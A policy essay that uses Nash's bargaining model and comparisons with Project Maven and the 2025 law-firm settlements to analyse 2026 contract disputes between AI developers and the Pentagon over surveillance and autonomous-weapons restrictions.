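It would be difficult to distinguish a blacklisting from an ordinary decision not to buy. The Pentagon has good reason to keep a model that may refuse orders out of its targeting software. Congress could let officials require contractors to leave such a model out of that software, but forbid officials to label its developer a security risk, or exclude the developer from unrelated work, just because it openly restricts some uses. Congress would also have to decide which uses are "high-risk", or a supplier could demand protection for almost any restriction.

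### Would rules be fairer than bargaining?

The argument for a statute is strongest on surveillance. If Congress had banned using purchased data to profile Americans in bulk before the dispute began, Anthropic could have accepted "all lawful uses" without giving up that protection. The ban would also have applied to every other developer's models, so no developer would have had to risk losing business to a rival willing to drop the limit.

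A statute would also address the Pentagon's complaint that an unelected company is setting limits on the military. Duffy, the digital policy expert, and Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, both want Congress to legislate. Toh wants Congress to write more detailed safeguards for AI in national security and to scrutinise independently how the technology is used.

The main objection to a statute is that it can be too rigid. A complete ban on fully autonomous weapons might rule out a defence the military later needs, and Congress could take years to correct the mistake. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting detailed rules expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review them. That would keep the rules current, but members who disliked the limits could remove them by not renewing them.

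An agency's standard clause is different because the customer writes it. Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" language in all of the Pentagon's AI contracts. That requirement was as uniform as a statute, and it treated developers equally by asking all of them to give up the same limits. If every agency had also adopted the March clause, a developer that lost an argument with the Pentagon could not have found better standard terms at the Treasury. The exception for Americans' data that the NSA was reportedly prepared to accept would also have been harder to get.

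The administration wants uniform terms because it thinks the military should not have to check a different list of restrictions for each model it uses. This concern is reasonable, especially if one operation combines several models. But uniform terms can still include restrictions. The Pentagon could get the same simplicity by putting the two exceptions in every contract.

Many suppliers want something narrower than either the Pentagon or its critics do: ordinary commercial terms, clear definitions and responsibility only for what they control. Some told GSA they might sell to agencies through other channels if its terms were too burdensome. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, still thought parts of the final clause could keep companies out of the government market.

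Basumallik and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to make sure the Pentagon applies its standards to developers "uniformly and transparently, not reactively". This would remove much of the unfairness in Anthropic's case, where the company had three days' notice of the penalty for refusing, but the standards themselves could still be bad.

Even a good statute would need someone to notice when officials broke it. On a classified network, that might be an inspector general, a congressional committee or an employee willing to report it. A developer with cleared staff and control of its own safeguards could also notice violations, but only if its contract let it monitor how its model was used. The March draft would have largely prevented such monitoring, so a general rule about how agencies handle their data could weaken a general rule about surveillance.

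## Why do these settlements tend to favour the government?

Without general rules, a developer gets whatever safety terms it can bargain for. A simple economic model of how two sides share the gains from a deal explains fairly well why a developer gets poor terms when the government can punish it, and why Anthropic reportedly got much better ones from the NSA. But the model leaves out other disadvantages for developers, several of which appear only after both sides have signed.

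### How two sides split a deal

The model comes from *The Bargaining Problem* by the mathematician John Nash (1950), which considers two people who could both gain by cooperating in more than one way. Nash gave each person a score of zero if they failed to agree, and measured every possible deal by how far it improved on that.

Nash did not try to describe offers and counter-offers. He listed conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet:

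- The two sides never choose a deal if another would make both of them better off.
- If their positions are identical, they gain equally.
- If they would choose a particular deal from a long list, they would also choose it from any shorter list that includes it.

He proved that the only rule that satisfies all of these is to choose the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. If the possible deals would bring the two sides gains of 9 and 1, 6 and 5, or 4 and 6, the products are 9, 30 and 24, so they agree on 6 and 5.

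Satisfaction has no natural unit, so for the proof we can choose units in which the deal with the highest product gives each side a gain of 1. No other deal can then have total gains above 2, because otherwise some lottery between it and the first deal would have a product above 1, the highest possible. We can now add imaginary deals until the list is symmetrical, still with no total above 2. The two sides are then in identical positions, so they choose a gain of 1 each. By the third condition, they make the same choice when we remove the imaginary deals.

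If the two sides can pay each other and each values its last dollar about as much as its first, the rule gives them equal profits. Suppose a contract is worth $300 million to a developer and the government together. (All figures for the model are invented.) They take $150 million each, because 150 times 150 is more than, say, 200 times 100.

### What a threat changes

In his first paper, Nash assumed that neither person could affect the other without the other's consent, so the worst either could do was walk away. That describes a customer who stops buying, but not a government that can also frighten a developer's other customers. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he extended the theory to threats. Each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and they then bargain from what each would get if those threats were carried out, instead of from what each would get by walking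 away.

Suppose that failure would cost the developer L and the government G, and that the deal is worth S in total. By agreeing, the two sides get S and also avoid both losses, so their combined gain is S + L + G. Each side gets half of this. The developer starts from −L, so its share of the deal is:

(S + L + G)/2 − L = S/2 − (L − G)/2

The government's share is S/2 + (L − G)/2, so the threat moves (L − G)/2 from the developer to the government. Officials can get better terms by making failure worse for the developer (raising L) or less harmful to the government (lowering G).

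| Situation (invented figures, $ million) | Developer's loss if talks fail | Government's loss if talks fail | Developer's share | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| A threat to the developer's other business | 200 | 50 | 75 | 225 |
| The same threat, with an even chance that a court blocks it | 100 on average | 50 | 125 | 175 |
| The same threat, but the government badly needs the product | 200 | 250 | 175 | 125 |

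When the government makes a threat and no court is involved, the developer gets only a quarter of the money. Yet both sides gain equally by Nash's measure, which compares each side's result with what it would have had if the talks had failed. The developer ends up at 75 instead of −200 and the government at 225 instead of −50, a gain of 275 each. A developer can therefore be right to sign a deal even when it has good reason to resent the terms.

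The court example assumes that the government loses 50 whatever the judge decides, perhaps because it has already paid to replace the product. If a court order would also prevent the government's loss, the developer would get about 113 instead of 125.

When the government would lose 250, the developer does better than it would with no threat, because carrying out the threat would hurt the government more than the developer. The NSA was probably in a similar position when it wanted Mythos, and its reported contract left out "any lawful use".

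A threat also has to be believable. Once talks have failed, carrying out the threat would leave the government 50 worse off than buying elsewhere, so a developer might expect officials to back down. Nash dealt with this by assuming that both sides are bound by their threats. Hegseth had a practical reason to follow through, because punishing one developer might get the Pentagon better terms from several others.

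Nash also assumed that the two sides bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) uses a different model, in which each side decides how tough to be and toughness raises the risk that the talks break down. The side that is more afraid of risk gets less, and in most of these disputes that is probably the developer. A company preparing to sell shares may give up a lot to avoid a small chance of disaster, while the Pentagon will still have its budget next year if the talks fail.

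Nash's model fits some parts of the 2026 disputes badly. In the model, rational, well-informed bargainers always reach a deal, so it cannot explain why Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to. Safety terms are also harder to divide than money, though two sides can still trade things they value differently. In one of Nash's examples, Jack gives Bill a pen that is worth 1 to Jack and 10 to Bill. Anthropic's new classifier was a little like the pen, because it was a fairly small concession for a company that already favoured safeguards, and it helped to end the export order. No such trade was available for the two exceptions, because Anthropic cared about them a great deal and the Pentagon objected to them on principle.

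### After the deal is signed

In the model, a signed deal is final, but the government can sometimes change what it promised without amending the contract. Suppose the developer's $150 million share consists of $100 million in cash and a safety clause that it values at $50 million. The clause requires the Pentagon to follow its own directive on autonomous weapons. If there is an even chance that the Pentagon will scrap the relevant part of the directive soon after signing, the clause is worth about $25 million, and the developer's share falls to about $125 million. The developer has no similar power over what it promised in return.

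The government can also check the developer's compliance much more easily than the developer can check the government's. When a model refuses a lawful request, the analyst who made it sees the refusal, but the developer may never find out if an analyst uses the model on a classified network to profile Americans. If the developer discovered one breach in ten, a penalty would have to be about ten times what officials gain from a breach to deter them. OpenAI's main stated remedy is to terminate its contract, which would do little harm to the Pentagon if other developers' models were already running on the same network.

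A promise to lift a ban has a similar weakness, because officials leave, change their minds or find that a colleague disagrees. In his letter withdrawing the export order, Lutnick expressly reserved the right to reinstate it. But a developer may be unable to take back what it gave, such as information about how its safeguards work.

A careful developer will foresee much of this and ask for something firmer than a promise, such as control of its own classifiers. It will also concede less for a promise it doubts. Officials would therefore sometimes get better terms if they could bind themselves and their successors, so even the government has a reason to want some of these limits in a statute.

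### While the dispute lasts

Delay usually helps the government, because it can use the time to bring in rivals. In the example, a developer facing a loss of 200 gets 175 when the government faces a loss of 250, but only 75 once a substitute for its product has cut the government's loss to 50. The Pentagon's position changed in roughly this way between February and October 2026, as it moved classified work from Claude to other models.

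Developers could prevent this if they all refused the same clause. But each of them gains by signing while the others refuse, and OpenAI believed that antitrust law stopped it from discussing terms with Anthropic. A developer that expects its rivals to sign may sign before its bargaining position gets worse.

Courts can reduce only the part of the developer's loss that comes after they rule. Suppose the developer loses half of the 200 in the first weeks, before any ruling, while customers are still working out what the government has banned. An even chance of winning in court saves it only 50 on average, so its expected loss is 150 and its share of the deal drops from 125 to 100.

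The officials who run the negotiation may not suffer the consequences if it fails. If the military loses a good model, analysts work more slowly and troops may face more danger, but the official who refused to compromise might even win praise for toughness. An official who feels only 50 of a loss of 250 will bargain as if the government would lose only 50, and hold out for 225 instead of 125. This can get the government excellent terms, but it also makes failure more likely, because the developer sees how badly the government needs the product and refuses to accept so little.

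The people a safety term protects take no part in the negotiation. Anthropic would have borne nearly all the losses from insisting on a limit to mass surveillance, while the benefit would have gone to Americans in general. A developer that cares only about its own profits will therefore give up such a limit too easily. Officials also claim to represent the public, however, and would say the developer is the one ignoring the public's interests.

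### Google's exit from Project Maven

In 2018, Google refused military work and suffered no comparable punishment. It had a contract worth about $9 million for part of Project Maven, which the Pentagon had launched the year before to apply machine learning to drone video and other intelligence. Google employees protested and staged walkouts. The company did not renew the contract, and Palantir took over the work.

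Donald Trump was President then too, and the Pentagon already had the power that became section 3252. Nothing suggests that officials considered using it. Google later returned to military AI, receiving one of the four awards made in July 2025.

The 2018 contract fits the model's case in which there is no threat and either side can walk away with almost no loss. The money was trivial for Google, and the Pentagon could find other companies to analyse video. The contract is therefore only weak evidence about what happens when the government depends on a developer, as it did on Anthropic. Dependence should improve a developer's terms, but it also gives officials a strong reason to become less dependent.

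Google's refusal did little to slow Project Maven. Congress gave it $221 million for 2020, and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the spending ceiling for Palantir's Maven Smart System from $480 million to $1.3 billion. Anthropic's Claude later ran in that system. Google kept its technology out of Maven for a time but could not stop the Pentagon from buying similar technology elsewhere. By 2026, Google had accepted weaker written limits than OpenAI did.

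### The law firms that settled and those that sued

A closer comparison is the Trump administration's campaign against large law firms in 2025. In March and April, the President issued executive orders against five firms, mostly citing their past clients, lawyers and diversity policies. The four orders that led to lawsuits restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and officials, suspended their lawyers' security clearances, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*.

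As with Anthropic, much of the pressure came through other customers. The law firm Jenner & Block, one of the five, earned 40 per cent of its income from government contractors. JURIST's *US federal court permanently blocks executive order targeting law firm* (2025) reports that Judge John Bates found the executive order forced the firm to "change its speech or suffer a serious injury to its livelihood".

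Paul Weiss settled within a week of the President's order against it. Eight other law firms made deals before he had issued any order against them. Jenner & Block, Perkins Coie, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued.

| | Nine firms that settled | Four firms that sued |
|---|---|---|
| Already under an executive order | Paul Weiss only | All four |
| What they gave | $940 million of free legal work in total; several also promised to change diversity policies | Nothing |
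| Result in 2025 | The President withdrew the order against Paul Weiss and issued none against the others | Judges permanently blocked all four orders, each within three months |
| What followed in 2026 | Subpoenas from the Justice Department | Subpoenas, and a hearing on the appeals that the Justice Department had already filed |

The firms that sued did better in court than Anthropic. Judges blocked at least part of every order within days of the lawsuits, while Anthropic waited 17 days for its first injunction and never got one against the FASCSA exclusion. The firms also had an easier case, because the President was punishing them largely for the clients they had represented, and he could not point to a product that might fail in combat.

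Brad Karp, chairman of the law firm Paul Weiss, told staff that clients were planning to leave and that the firm could not survive a long dispute. The firm said that winning in court would not have changed clients' belief that the administration disliked it. This is a serious problem for any company in this position, because clients may still leave after a judge blocks the government's order. Still, Jenner & Block depended heavily on government contractors and sued anyway, so dependence alone does not explain which firms settled.

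The firms settled for surprisingly little. They were not selling the government anything, so S is zero in the model, and a firm facing a loss of L should pay half of L if the government loses nothing from the dispute. Paul Weiss promised $40 million of free work, which implies an expected loss of only $80 million, though Karp had said that the order could easily have destroyed the firm. He may have exaggerated, or the firm's good chance of winning in court may have reduced the settlement. Paul Weiss also made concessions that are hard to value in dollars, such as ending its diversity policies.

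Later firms promised more, between $100 million and $125 million each, although no order had yet targeted them. That may be because each settlement made the threat more believable to the next firm, just as each developer's signature in 2026 made the others easier to replace. Rachel Cohen, who had left the law firm Skadden in protest, and the law professor Kevin Cope compared the firms' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by giving in but all would do better by holding out together.

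The campaign also changed how law firms outside the dispute behaved. By the end of July 2025, 46 of the 50 highest-earning firms had removed or edited diversity material on their websites, and Reuters found that major firms were challenging government policies in court much less often. If officials mainly wanted these changes, the free legal work was a minor part of what they gained.

The firms that settled still faced pressure from the government. In July 2026 the Justice Department demanded records and depositions from 14 firms (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026, *Trump administration discloses subpoenas to law firms in fight with US lawyer group*). The demands arose from a lawsuit by the American Bar Association, which wanted to see the communications of Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals without holding a government job. All nine firms that had settled received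 subpoenas, and some feared a new executive order if they resisted, according to a New York Times report quoted in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026).

The subpoenas also went to the firms that had sued, so they were not a penalty for settling. But more than a year later, a firm that had settled to escape an executive order could still worry about getting one. Masnick, a harsh critic of the settlements, takes this as proof that the firms should have fought. But the firms' promises may be no more reliable than the government's. He notes that it is unclear how much of the free work the firms ever did, and that Hogan Lovells, which has merged with one of the nine firms that settled, denies that the deal binds the merged firm.

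The government has also wavered in court. On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals against the four law firms, then changed its mind the next day. At the hearing on 14 May, the department's lawyer focused on the President's control of security clearances and argued that courts could not review it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026). This was sensible, because judges defer most to the government on security. For the same reason, a developer with models on classified networks should expect less help from the courts than a law firm gets.

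### When a developer can expect better terms

A developer with technology that nobody else can supply is in a much stronger position than most government contractors. This fits the model, since the government may then lose more than the developer. But few developers are in that position at any one time, and they may not stay there for long. Being the only supplier also helps little if the officials running the talks don't feel the loss. The NSA needed Mythos, for example, but Hegseth kept his designation in place.

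Court rulings can also help a developer that never sues. After Judge Lin's decision, the next developer has good reason to think that a ban on all commercial activity would fail. Suppose it would then lose only its work connected to the Pentagon, which reduces its loss from 200 to 60. If the government would still lose 50, the developer gets 145 and the government 155, which is almost even. This result requires the developer's customers to trust the ruling too, because a bank that still fears the administration can cancel its contract even if the law is on the developer's side.

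Refusing can also bring in business. By June 2025, 11 companies, including Microsoft and Morgan Stanley, were reportedly moving legal work from firms that had settled to firms that had fought the President. A client may reasonably prefer a lawyer who does not back down under pressure. But the firms that sued also reported anxious clients and lost work, so it is hard to tell whether they gained overall. Anthropic had a surge of new users in March 2026, but this probably did little to offset the business contracts it lost.

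Large buyers normally get good terms, and few people would call it coercion when a supermarket negotiates a low price with a farmer. In the model, the government can likewise get better terms without threatening the developer. If it could get a benefit of 100 from a rival's product, it would accept no less than 100 from this developer. The two sides would split the remaining 200 evenly, leaving the developer with 100 and the government with 200. Google may have been in roughly this position in April 2026, when the Pentagon already had agreements with OpenAI and xAI. A one-sided contract is therefore not enough to show that officials threatened anyone.

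A supermarket usually cannot tell its other suppliers to stop doing business with a particular farmer. Hegseth tried a very similar tactic against Anthropic, and the government's ordinary buying power does not explain or justify it. Lin's ruling removed most of this extra leverage, though the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon keep its power over contractors' military work.
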